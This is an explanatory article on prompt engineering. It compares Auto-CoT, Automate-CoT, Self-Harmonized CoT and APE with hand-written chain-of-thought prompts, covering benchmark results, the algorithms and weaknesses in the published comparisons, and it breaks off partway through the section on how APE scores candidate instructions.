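# Automatic chain-of-thought prompting and automatic prompt engineering compared with hand-written prompts

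## The parts of a prompt and the ways to produce them

A prompt is the text given to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of writing to continue whatever text it receives. The quality of the reply depends on the prompt, often in ways that are hard to predict from reading it. People who use these models therefore try different prompts and keep the ones that work, which is called prompt engineering. Researchers have also built procedures that automate part of this work.

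Two of the best-known procedures for producing prompts automatically date from 2022. Auto-CoT builds a prompt's worked examples, while the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) searches for the sentence that tells the model what to do. Whether their prompts are better than hand-written ones depends a good deal on which hand-written prompts they are compared with.

### One prompt in four versions

Here is a short prompt for arithmetic word problems:

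```
Solve the problem and give the answer as a number.

Problem: A baker makes 3 trays of 6 rolls and sells 5 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Answer: 13

Problem: A library has 4 shelves of 12 books and lends out 9. How many books are left?
Answer:
```

The first line is the instruction, which states the task in words. The baker problem and its answer form an exemplar, a solved example for the model to imitate. The library problem is the query, the new question for the model to answer. The field labels, colons, capitals and blank lines make up the format, and any of them could change without altering the prompt's meaning.

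The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. Many authors write "demonstration" for exemplar, and Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey that tries to settle the field's terms, call the instruction a "directive". Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, put the anatomy into one line:

$$P(x) = [I, e_1, \dots, e_k, x]$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $e_1$ to $e_k$ are the exemplars and $x$ is the query. Some prompts have no exemplars and some have no instruction.

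The prompt above is a very small few-shot prompt; experiments often use about eight exemplars. Without the baker problem, it becomes a zero-shot prompt. Neither version contains reasoning. Two other versions lead the model to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before the answer.

| Version | Exemplar | Text after the query |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | "Answer:" |
| Few-shot | Baker problem, then "Answer: 13" | "Answer:" |
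| Zero-Shot-CoT | None | "Answer: Let's think step by step." |
| Manual-CoT | Baker problem, then "Answer: 3 trays of 6 rolls make 18 rolls. 18 − 5 = 13. The answer is 13." | "Answer:" |

In Manual-CoT, the first of these methods, a person writes the reasoning for a handful of exemplars by hand. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found that the largest models of the time then produced similar reasoning for new problems and solved far more of the hard ones.

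A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the exemplars and put "Let's think step by step" after the query. That phrase, the same for every task, was enough to make the model produce a chain of thought.

Zero-Shot-CoT needs two calls to the model. The first produces the reasoning. The second feeds the query and the reasoning back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A small program then takes the first number from the reply. Manual-CoT can skip the second call because its exemplars all end the same way, and the model copies that ending.

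Kojima and colleagues ran all four versions on OpenAI's text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, the zero-shot prompt got 17.7% right, a few-shot prompt with eight exemplars 33.8%, Zero-Shot-CoT 78.7% and Manual-CoT 93.0%. The ranking was the same on GSM8K, a harder set, with scores of 10.4%, 15.6%, 40.7% and 48.7%. Most of the gain came from having the model reason at all, and hand-written exemplars added a smaller amount. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz about everyday knowledge, Zero-Shot-CoT did slightly worse than the plain zero-shot prompt (64.6% against 68.8%).

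Those are 2022 models, and the versions have since become harder to tell apart. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, reasoning models generate an internal chain of thought. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models answered at length a third of the time anyway. For the most accurate of their 36 models, a chain of thought added 2.7 points over direct answers that were only requested and 16.0 points over direct answers that were forced. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. A "zero-shot" score from 2026 may therefore reflect a good deal of reasoning, whereas Kojima and colleagues' 17.7% reflected little or none.

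### Why people wanted to automate the writing

Manual-CoT performed best in the 2022 comparison, but a person has to write its exemplars. Wei and colleagues said this takes minimal effort when a prompt needs only a few. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who introduced Auto-CoT in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, called the effort nontrivial because a person has to think up both good questions and the reasoning for them, and different tasks need different exemplars.

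Wei and colleagues used the same eight exemplars for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks, so not every dataset needs its own set. But exemplars written for one kind of task work less well on a different kind. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model exemplars from CommonsenseQA, it solved 27.0% of MultiArith problems, against 88.2% with exemplars written for arithmetic. The CommonsenseQA exemplars lowered accuracy less on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems (31.9% against 39.0%), probably because both datasets are multiple-choice and their answers look alike. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the need to write a new prompt for each reasoning task as a disadvantage of the original method.

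Results also depend on who writes the reasoning, which is a more awkward problem. In Wei and colleagues' paper, three co-authors independently wrote reasoning for the same exemplars, and the team tested each set on Google's LaMDA 137B. One task was to work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. Annotator A's reasoning gave 99.6% accuracy, B's 77.5% and C's 71.4%. Exemplars without reasoning gave about 50%, which is chance.

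Zhang and colleagues cite this gap of 28.2 points between A and C as part of the case for choosing exemplars carefully, but it is the largest gap in the paper. On GSM8K the three annotators scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%, with C highest, so A's prompts were not the best on every task. C's coin-flip score also had a standard deviation of 11.1 points across five random orderings of the exemplars, so some of the difference may have little to do with C's prose. Still, all three annotators were researchers who knew the method well. In a preliminary test on another task, reversing a list of five items, two co-authors tried their best but failed to write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

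As a remedy, Wei and colleagues suggested in their appendix having a language model write the chains of thought, and perhaps tuning them on labelled examples. Kojima and colleagues left open how to automatically find a better phrase than "Let's think step by step". By the end of that year, Auto-CoT had used a language model to write the chains, without the tuning, and APE had made progress on finding a better phrase automatically.

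### Four kinds of change

Replacing one person's prompt with another's usually changes several things at once, and their effects are easy to confuse. Four are worth distinguishing: the wording, the choice of exemplars, their order and the format.

Wording affects accuracy even when the meaning barely changes. In Kojima and colleagues' test on MultiArith, the standard phrase scored 78.7%, "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5%, and "Let's think" scored only 57.5%. Newer models can show the same weakness. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports differences of up to 15 points between phrasings of identical questions in early checkpoints of Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of models. Training on deliberately varied prompts cut the variation roughly in half.

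The borrowed CommonsenseQA exemplars show how much the choice of exemplars can matter, and their order can matter just as much. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four exemplars of positive and negative sentiment, without reasoning, and shuffled their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat labels near the end of the prompt, so ending with two negative exemplars pushed it towards "Negative". Order seems to matter less when exemplars include reasoning. Based on Wei and colleagues' figures, Zhang and colleagues put the effect of reordering below 2% in most tasks, with the coin flip as an exception.

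Format is the hardest of the four to define, because authors use the word differently. Zhao and colleagues use it for the whole template, including any task description and the label names, so some of their "format" changes also change the wording. A narrower definition is more useful, in which a format change keeps the meaning the same, such as replacing "Problem:" with "PROBLEM -" or a line break with a space. *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025) likewise divides prompts into content and format, and it counts a request for structured output, such as JSON, as content. That seems right, since such a request changes what the model has to produce. Under this definition, one can measure the effect of format by its spread, the difference between a prompt's best and worst accuracy across equivalent formats.

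A prompt may hold up well under one kind of change and badly under another. For example, if a procedure picks an instruction from a hundred phrasings that all use the same template, it has compared wordings but not formats.

### How a procedure chooses a prompt

A prompt optimiser is a procedure that searches for a prompt by scoring candidates on examples. The optimiser model proposes or rewrites candidates during the search, and the target model answers queries with the finished prompt. One model can play both roles, but many methods use a stronger one as the optimiser. In one of Wan and colleagues' set-ups, a PaLM 2 model called text-bison answered the questions while another, text-unicorn, worked on the instructions.

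The search also needs labelled examples, meaning questions with known answers. Those used to choose among candidates form the validation set. With $n$ such examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the aim is to find

$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(f(P(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the target model's output and $g$ is the score, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In words: run each candidate prompt on all the validation questions and keep the one with the highest average.

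That average overstates how good the winner is. Suppose 32 candidates each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the validation set has 50 questions. If the candidates' mistakes were independent, the luckiest would score about 83%. The extra 13 points come only from picking the highest score, and they would disappear on new questions. Researchers therefore keep a separate test set, which they use only to measure the prompt they have already chosen. Wan and colleagues used 20% of each task's data for validation and the other 80% for testing. The names of these sets also vary. The APE paper, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), scores candidates on what it calls training examples, which serve as a validation set.

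Wan and colleagues make a related complaint about the label "zero-shot". Many methods that search for an instruction are called zero-shot because the finished prompt has no exemplars, but almost all of them need labelled data to find that prompt. A person writing an instruction from scratch may have no labelled data.

### Two jobs with two human baselines

Auto-CoT automates the writing of exemplars, which people would otherwise do by hand, so Zhang and colleagues mainly compared it with Manual-CoT, using the exemplars that Wei and colleagues had written. Auto-CoT still uses a hand-written phrase, "Let's think step by step", to elicit the reasoning. It isn't a prompt optimiser in the sense above, because it does no scoring on labelled examples.

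APE automates the instruction. Zhou and colleagues compared it mainly with instructions that people had written, and they tested both kinds without exemplars.

Both papers report that automatic prompts match or exceed human ones, but the results can't be combined because one paper tests instructions and the other tests exemplars. An instruction found by search could beat every hand-written instruction and still do worse than eight good exemplars that a person wrote in an hour. Automatic exemplars could also match hand-written ones on a task where a better instruction would have made exemplars unnecessary. The MultiArith scores show how much the choice of hand-written prompt can affect a comparison. People wrote both the zero-shot prompt, which scored 17.7%, and the Manual-CoT prompt, which scored 93.0% with the same model on the same problems. An automatic prompt that scored 80% would have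 beaten the first by more than 60 points and lost to the second by 13.

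## Building worked examples automatically: Auto-CoT

Before designing Auto-CoT, Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious way to automate Manual-CoT, and the results surprised them. They searched for questions similar to the query and had the model write out the solutions with "Let's think step by step". Researchers had already used similarity search to choose exemplars for other tasks.

They ran GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) on the 600 problems of MultiArith. For each query they retrieved the eight most similar problems from the rest of the dataset, or drew eight at random, and the model wrote the solutions in both cases. Accuracy was 82.8% with similar exemplars and 86.2% with random ones, compared with 91.7% for Manual-CoT. Both automatic prompts beat Zero-Shot-CoT's 78.7%, so the model gained from exemplars with solutions it had written itself, but it gained less when the exemplars resembled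 the query.

### How similar exemplars spread an error

In one query from the paper, a chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, each potato takes 9 minutes, and the model has to work out how long the rest will take. The correct answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. Similarity search found exemplars with the same problem but different numbers, and in each the model had calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. In one exemplar, 2 of 9 potatoes remain at 3 minutes each, and the solution gives 21 minutes instead of 6. With these exemplars, the model answered 135 minutes, the time for all 15 potatoes. With random exemplars about photo albums and restaurant bills, it answered 63, even though the restaurant solution was also wrong because it added eight children to a sum in dollars.

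Zero-Shot-CoT had failed on 128 of the 600 problems. Similar exemplars left 60 of these unsolved (46.9%), and random exemplars left only 33 (25.8%). On the 472 problems that Zero-Shot-CoT had solved, the overall scores imply about 43 new errors with similar exemplars and 50 with random ones. Similar exemplars therefore did worse only on the problems that Zero-Shot-CoT had already failed, as one would expect if the model was copying its own mistakes.

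The mistakes are also concentrated among similar problems. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 problems into eight groups by similarity, Zero-Shot-CoT failed on 52.3% of one group, compared with 21.3% overall. A query from that group will tend to get exemplars from the same group, where about half the solutions are wrong, often in the same way.

Choosing similar exemplars may hurt accuracy even when their reasoning is correct. Zhang and colleagues blamed errors copied from the exemplars, because retrieval did best of all on two datasets where people had written the reasoning. That evidence is weak, since retrieval beat random selection by only 48.0% to 47.6% on GSM8K and 39.7% to 36.2% on AQUA-RAT, or about five questions in 1,319 and nine in 254. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models up to 128 exemplars with the datasets' own reasoning.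 On geometry, number theory and detective stories, the most similar exemplars did worse than the least similar or unselected ones. They suggest that two problems can look alike and still need different methods.

### The algorithm

Auto-CoT builds one prompt for a whole dataset, using exemplars that differ from one another. It takes a batch of questions without answers and the number of exemplars, $k$. Zhang and colleagues used as many exemplars as the hand-written prompts did, eight for most tasks and four to seven for the others. The procedure then runs as follows.

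1. Turn each question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a small language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together.
2. Divide the vectors into $k$ clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and keeps adjusting the centres until they settle.
3. Within each cluster, sort the questions by their distance from the centre.
4. Starting with the nearest question, have the target model solve it by Zero-Shot-CoT.
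5. Accept the first question that has at most 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) and whose reasoning has at most five steps, as counted by line breaks. On arithmetic tasks with numerical answers, the answer must also appear in the reasoning.
6. Join the $k$ accepted exemplars, then add the query and "Let's think step by step".

The one quantity that Auto-CoT minimises is the k-means objective,

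$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{q\in C_i}\lVert v(q)-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

where $v(q)$ is the vector of question $q$ and $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $C_i$. This measures how tightly the questions group together. Accuracy doesn't enter into it. Auto-CoT therefore optimises coverage of question types, on the assumption that a prompt with one exemplar of each type will work well. Since it never scores a prompt, it has no way to notice that a particular one is bad.

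Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiArith whether it helps to choose the question nearest each cluster's centre. They used only exemplars with correct answers, to keep wrong solutions from affecting the comparison. Accuracy was 93.7% with the nearest questions, 89.2% with random questions from each cluster and 88.7% with the farthest questions. Typical questions seem to make better exemplars than unusual ones, at least on this dataset.

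The basic method needs all the questions in advance, which is awkward for a service that receives them over time. Zhang and colleagues also built a streaming version for this case. It answers the first batch of 30 questions with Zero-Shot-CoT and stores the solutions, then uses them to build exemplars for the next batch, and so on. From the second batch onwards, its accuracy on MultiArith was comparable to Manual-CoT's, although one question in a batch of 30 changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

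### How many exemplars are right

Zhang and colleagues support the clustering with a short calculation. If all the model's errors fall into just one of eight clusters, they calculate that taking one question from each cluster gives a better than 7/8 (87.5%) chance that all eight exemplars are right.

This is a slip. The assumption guarantees only that at least seven of the eight exemplars are right. All eight are right only if the exemplar from the bad cluster is right, which has probability $1-e$, where $e$ is the cluster's error rate. At the measured error rate of 52.3%, that probability is 47.7%.

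The assumption is also unlikely to hold exactly, since the errors in the paper range from potatoes to restaurant bills and cake sales. More generally, if cluster $i$ has error rate $e_i$ and the procedure draws one question at random from each,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong exemplars}]=\sum_{i=1}^{8}e_i, \qquad P(\text{all right})=\prod_{i=1}^{8}(1-e_i)$$

With clusters of equal size, the expected number of wrong exemplars on MultiArith is 8 × 21.3% ≈ 1.7. Eight questions drawn at random from the whole dataset would give the same number, but clustering makes it less likely that several of the wrong exemplars show the same mistake.

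The filters in step 5 make wrong exemplars rarer. Over three builds of each prompt, they cut the average number of wrong exemplars from 1.3 to 0.3 of eight on MultiArith, and from 3.3 to 0.7 on SVAMP, another set of word problems. The filters need little computation and no labels because they rely on length, and long questions and long solutions go wrong more often. They helped less with everyday knowledge. The average fell only from 3.3 to 2.7 of seven on CommonsenseQA, and stayed at 2.3 of six on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on several facts.

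Even the prompts printed in the paper contain mistakes. In one GSM8K exemplar, Sloane counts 100 customers on the first day and 150 on the second, and the total by the third day is 500. The solution gives 500 as the third day's count, but the correct answer is 250. In a CommonsenseQA exemplar, the model concludes that a hostel is the place to store a large container.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter by varying the share of wrong exemplars on MultiArith. Auto-CoT's accuracy didn't fall much even when half of its exemplars were wrong. Wrong solutions lowered accuracy more when the exemplars came from the query's own cluster, which fits the potato example.

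Another test suggests why the model tolerates some errors but not others. The team took the hand-written exemplars for MultiArith, which give 91.7% accuracy, and shuffled one component at a time. Mismatched questions lowered accuracy to 73.8%, mismatched reasoning to 43.8% and mismatched answers to 17.0%. A wrong solution can still show the model how reasoning leads to an answer, but not if the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. This supports requiring the answer to appear in the reasoning.

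### Results on ten tasks

The main experiment compared Auto-CoT with Manual-CoT on ten datasets, again with text-davinci-002. Auto-CoT's scores are averages of three runs.

| Task | Questions | Manual-CoT (%) | Auto-CoT (%) | Wrong exemplars per Auto-CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 0.3 of 8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 1.7 of 8 |
| AddSub | 395 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 1.7 of 8 |
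| AQUA-RAT | 254 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 1.0 of 4 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 1.0 of 8 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 0.7 of 8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 2.7 of 7 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 2.3 of 6 |
| Last letters | 500 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 0 of 4 |
| Coin flip | 500 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 0 of 8 |

Auto-CoT scores higher than Manual-CoT on nine of the ten benchmarks and ties on the other, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it "consistently matches or exceeds" hand-written exemplars. "Matches" is the better word, because eight of the ten differences are one point or less. On GSM8K, a score near 47% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of test questions alone, so a one-point lead there is weak evidence. The consistency of Auto-CoT's lead is more persuasive than any single margin, but it depends on where the Manual-CoT scores come from.

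Zhang and colleagues copied the Manual-CoT scores in this table from Wei and colleagues' paper rather than running the method themselves. In Kojima and colleagues' run on the same model, Manual-CoT scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, both higher than Auto-CoT's scores. With those scores as the baseline, two of Auto-CoT's nine wins become losses.

The exemplars also differed in how closely they fitted the tasks. One hand-written set served five of the six arithmetic datasets, whereas Auto-CoT built a new set for each dataset from that dataset's test questions, without their answers. The table therefore partly measures the advantage of tailored exemplars over general ones, and a person could have tailored them too. Auto-CoT led by about two questions on AQUA-RAT, the one arithmetic dataset with its own hand-written set.

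On the two everyday-knowledge tasks, the hand-written exemplars with their reasoning removed outperformed both Auto-CoT and the full hand-written exemplars, scoring 79.5% on CommonsenseQA and 65.9% on StrategyQA. Including reasoning in the exemplars may lower accuracy on such questions, whether a person or a model writes it.

A second experiment used Codex, OpenAI's model for programming (code-davinci-002), on three of the arithmetic datasets. Auto-CoT scored higher than Manual-CoT on AddSub (91.9% to 84.6%) and GSM8K (62.8% to 59.4%) but lower on MultiArith (93.2% to 96.8%). The GSM8K win is again doubtful, because Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, list Manual-CoT at 63.1% on that dataset with the same model, slightly above Auto-CoT. They also shuffled the hand-written exemplars ten times and got scores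 as low as 59.8%, so the order of the exemplars alone can produce a gap about as large as Auto-CoT's lead.

### Reruns on other models

*Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (Jin and Lu, 2024) compared Auto-CoT with hand-written exemplars on the same ten tasks, using newer models. On GPT-3.5, the hand-written exemplars averaged 80.9% and Auto-CoT averaged 79.2%, scoring lower on seven of the ten tasks. On Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, the hand-written exemplars averaged 74.8% and Auto-CoT 71.7%. These results are better evidence than the original table, which favored Auto-CoT, and they slightly favor hand-written exemplars.

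The coin flip task accounts for 2.6 of the 3.1 points between the averages on Mixtral, where Auto-CoT scored 71.4% on the task and hand-written exemplars scored 97.0%. Jin and Lu noticed that the hand-written solutions work by counting the flips and checking whether the number is even, while the model-written ones work by tracking the coin from person to person. Mixtral is bad at this tracking. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could do it, and Auto-CoT scored higher than hand-written exemplars on this task with both models.

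Coverage of question types can hardly explain either outcome, because every coin-flip question follows one template, with different names and a different pattern of flips, which leaves clustering little to separate. The exemplars differed in their solution method. A target model that writes its own exemplars will demonstrate the method it produces most readily, which isn't always the method it carries out best.

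Results on smaller models are more erratic. Fang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *CDW-CoT*, ran Auto-CoT on two of Meta's open-weight models. On MultiArith, it scored far below Zero-Shot-CoT, with 44.2% against 71.0% on LLaMA2-13B and 68.8% against 90.0% on LLaMA3-8B. Its results against Manual-CoT were mixed across six tasks. Hand-written exemplars also scored 44.2% on MultiArith with LLaMA2-13B, so the low score there wasn't specific to automatic ones.

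One possible cause is the program that extracts the answers. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, scored the same GSM8K solutions from Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. When they searched for the dataset's answer marker, the score was 3.0%, because the model rarely wrote the marker after seeing a single exemplar. When they asked the model to state its final answer as a number, the score was 86.9%.

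### Choosing exemplars with labels: Automate-CoT

If some questions have known answers, a procedure can discard wrong solutions and test which exemplars work together. Shum and colleagues do both in Automate-CoT, a different method from Auto-CoT. The model first writes a solution for each of a set of labelled questions. The procedure then discards every solution with a wrong final answer, keeps a pool of 100, and searches the pool for the best four to eight exemplars. Checking the answer is a stronger test than limiting the length, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is correct, especially in multiple choice, where a guess is right one time in five.

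The search treats each place in the prompt as a lottery over the pool. At first every exemplar has the same chance of filling a given place. The procedure draws several complete sets of exemplars, measures how well the target model predicts the right answers with each set, and adjusts the odds. For place $i$, with odds $p_i$, it estimates the gradient

$$g_i=\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\mathcal{L}(T_s)-\bar{\mathcal{L}}\big)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_{i,s})$$

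and moves $p_i$ a small step in the opposite direction. Here $T_s$ is the $s$-th set of the $S$ drawn, $t_{i,s}$ is the exemplar it has in place $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability) and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss of all the sets. An exemplar becomes more likely when the sets that contain it do better than average. This is a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, and it needs no access to the model's internal weights. Shum and colleagues used 100 labelled questions for the updates and another 100 as a validation set to pick the final combination. They put the cost for GPT-3.5 at about $4.70.

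Unlike Auto-CoT, Automate-CoT is a prompt optimiser in the full sense. Averaged over eleven tasks, it scored 70.6% on text-davinci-002 against 68.0% for Manual-CoT, and 76.9% against 74.2% on Codex. On GSM8K with text-davinci-002, Automate-CoT scored 49.7%, Auto-CoT 47.9% and Manual-CoT 46.9%. The main version still uses human writing, because hand-written exemplars guide the model when it fills the pool. Starting from "Let's think step by step" instead lowered the GSM8K score only slightly, to 49.1%.

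In a further test, GPT-3.5 averaged 73.8% over the eleven tasks with exemplars chosen as in Auto-CoT, by k-means with one per cluster. It averaged 73.6% with hand-written exemplars (Manual-CoT), 72.6% with exemplars retrieved by word overlap with the query, and 76.4% with Automate-CoT, which uses labels to select exemplars. The k-means exemplars for GSM8K mostly had three or four steps, and Shum and colleagues think the selection missed harder questions. They had found that nine-step exemplars helped on long problems and hurt on short ones, while a mixture did reasonably well on both. Auto-CoT's five-step limit, which keeps errors out, also excludes long demonstrations.

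Automate-CoT's gains are larger than its run-to-run noise. Over three runs, the variance on the reasoning tasks was at most 0.29 on text-davinci-002 and 0.95 on Codex (standard deviations of about half a point and one point). Three different random training sets gave 67.3%, 67.6% and 67.9% on GSM8K with Codex. The order of the chosen exemplars mattered somewhat. Five random reorderings scored between 66.6% and 67.8%, compared with 68.4% for the selected order.

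The size of the gains over hand-written exemplars is less certain, because the baseline scores differ between tables. On SVAMP, Manual-CoT scores 68.9% and Automate-CoT 73.3% in one table, but 73.5% and 76.1% in another. Automate-CoT also needs a large enough pool of exemplars to choose from. With a pool of ten, it did no better than the hand-written prompt, but with 20 or more it outperformed it.

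Fang and colleagues' CDW-CoT builds a different prompt for each query. It learns separate odds for each cluster from labelled questions. For a new query it mixes these odds, with weights proportional to $\exp(-d_i/T)$, where $d_i$ is the distance from the query to the centre of cluster $i$ and $T$ controls how strongly the nearest cluster dominates. The reported gains are very large. On MultiArith with LLaMA2-13B, for example, CDW-CoT reached 85.6% and Auto-CoT 44.2%. But most of CDW-CoT's percentages are consistent with test sets as small as 90 questions for MultiArith and 39 for AQUA-RAT, while the baselines' percentages are consistent with the full datasets. When Fang and colleagues removed the clustering, accuracy on AQUA-RAT fell from 35.9% to 23.1%, a difference of five questions out of 39. Until someone repeats the comparison on equal terms, it is weak evidence of how much tailoring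 adds.

### Rewriting the solutions: Self-Harmonized CoT

Like Auto-CoT, Jin and Lu's Self-Harmonized CoT (ECHO) needs no labels, but it rewrites the generated solutions. Jin and Lu argued that exemplars chosen for variety also vary in style and method, which gives the model no clear pattern to follow. ECHO first clusters the questions and generates solutions with Zero-Shot-CoT, as Auto-CoT does. It then removes one exemplar's solution, has the model solve that question again with all the other exemplars in the prompt, and keeps the new solution. Each round repeats this for every exemplar, and the solutions grow more alike over several rounds.

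After four rounds, ECHO averaged 82.0% over the ten tasks on GPT-3.5, compared with 79.2% for Auto-CoT and 80.9% for hand-written exemplars. A simpler setting with one round matched the hand-written exemplars at 80.9%. The 1.1-point lead over hand-written exemplars is probably somewhat inflated, because Jin and Lu chose four rounds after comparing scores on the same benchmarks. On Mixtral, ECHO scored 74.0%, above Auto-CoT at 71.7% but just below the hand-written exemplars at 74.8%.

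Accuracy doesn't keep improving with more rounds. After 32 rounds, it had declined, and the model was squeezing several steps into single equations crowded with units. The method also relies on one style suiting every question. When Jin and Lu mixed 500 GSM8K problems with 500 StrategyQA questions and built one prompt for both, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2% on GSM8K and from 59.7% to 58.0% on StrategyQA.

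Jin and Lu also halved the number of exemplars in each prompt. Hand-written prompts lost 1.3 points and ECHO lost 0.8, but Auto-CoT went from 79.2% to 79.3%. If Auto-CoT's exemplars worked by covering the types of question in a dataset, removing half of them should have lowered its score.

### The author of the reasoning

Auto-CoT uses clustering to choose the questions and has the target model write the reasoning, whereas people do both in Manual-CoT. Studies from 2026 separate the effects of these changes and attribute more of Auto-CoT's performance to the model's own reasoning.

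Pushkin and colleagues removed the clustering. They drew exemplar questions at random from GSM8K's training set and compared the dataset's human-written solutions with solutions that the target model wrote after "Let's think step by step". They kept only model-written solutions with correct answers, so this version does use labels. The table shows accuracy with eight exemplars, averaged over ten random draws. For the dataset's solutions, it shows the best result from several ways of presenting and scoring them.

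| Target model | Dataset's solutions (%) | Model's own solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 82.0 |

Their explanation is that solutions in an unfamiliar style force the model to imitate the style as well as solve the problem. But the human baseline here is weaker than the one Auto-CoT was compared with, because the dataset's solutions were answers to homework-style problems and weren't designed as prompt exemplars. The gains also don't show that exemplars helped, since Mathstral scored 86.1% with Zero-Shot-CoT, which uses none.

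Careful filtering may also matter less than it did in 2022. When Pushkin and colleagues cut off rambling text and removed solutions with gaps in the reasoning, accuracy changed by −0.5 to +0.6 points, with no consistent gain. But they had already removed wrong answers, which Auto-CoT can't do.

Chung and colleagues found that in longer prompts, too, solutions written by the target model worked better than the datasets' solutions or those from a stronger model. This held even for some sets in which every solution had a wrong answer, whereas Auto-CoT's examples contain only occasional mistakes. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that more capable models can make better use of reasoning that isn't their own.

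## Searching for an instruction automatically: APE

APE searches for an instruction by testing candidates. A model proposes dozens of instructions, and the procedure tries them on questions with known answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Most of the effort goes into this testing, whereas Auto-CoT writes exemplars and never checks whether the finished prompt works. Newer papers such as *SPEAR* (2026) use "APE" to mean automatic prompt engineering in general.

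### The objective

Zhou and colleagues think of a language model as a computer and of an instruction as a program for it. People can't tell how well such a program will work by reading it, so they have to run it. The aim is to find

$$\rho^{\star}=\arg\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\big[f(\rho,Q,A)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is a candidate instruction, $Q$ is a question and $A$ is its correct answer. The function $f$ measures how well the target model answers $Q$ with $\rho$ in front of it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages $f$ over all the question-answer pairs the task could produce, and APE estimates this average from a labelled sample.

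This is the usual objective of a prompt optimiser, restricted to prompts that contain only an instruction and a query. Because $f$ depends on the target model, the best instruction for one model may not be the best for another.

### Proposing candidates

The instruction $\rho$ could be any sentence, so APE needs a way to start with plausible ones. It uses a method from *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether a model can infer a task from a few solved cases and put it into words. The paper's prompt describes a friend who received an instruction and five inputs and wrote an output for each. It lists the five input-output pairs and ends with "The instruction was", leaving the model to complete the sentence with its guess.

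Honovich and colleagues used OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which both papers call InstructGPT, to write the instructions and to follow them. For each set of five pairs, they took the model's single most likely continuation as the instruction. Over 24 tasks, the model's instructions led to an average accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 66.4% for instructions from people who had seen the same pairs. Some of the model's instructions were close but useless. For antonyms, 60% were "Reverse the input", which the model followed by spelling the word backwards.

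APE collects many guesses at the instruction and tests them. Its forward mode uses the friend puzzle unchanged, with the missing instruction after the input-output pairs. Its reverse mode puts the gap before the pairs ("I instructed my friend to ..."). This suits tasks in which the instruction naturally comes first, but it requires a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text.

A person still has to write the template that prompts the model for an instruction, and its wording matters. In an early round of experiments by Zhou and colleagues, APE matched human instructions on 19 of the 24 tasks with the forward template and on 13 with the reverse one. A different reverse template improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. APE therefore moves some of the manual writing from the instruction to the template, although one template can serve many tasks.

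The choice of pairs matters too. When the task was to turn active sentences into passive ones, one set of five pairs produced the instruction "to use the passive voice", which gave 100% accuracy. Another set produced an instruction to reverse the order of subject and object, which gave 17%. Zhou and colleagues saw no relevant difference between the two sets and concluded that the candidates should come from many different sets.

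### Scoring them

There are two ways to score a candidate. Execution accuracy gives 1 if the model's reply matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, with some leniency for tasks that have several acceptable answers. Log probability measures how likely the target model was to give the correct answer:

$$f(\rho,Q,A)=\log P\big(A \mid [\rho;Q]\big)$$

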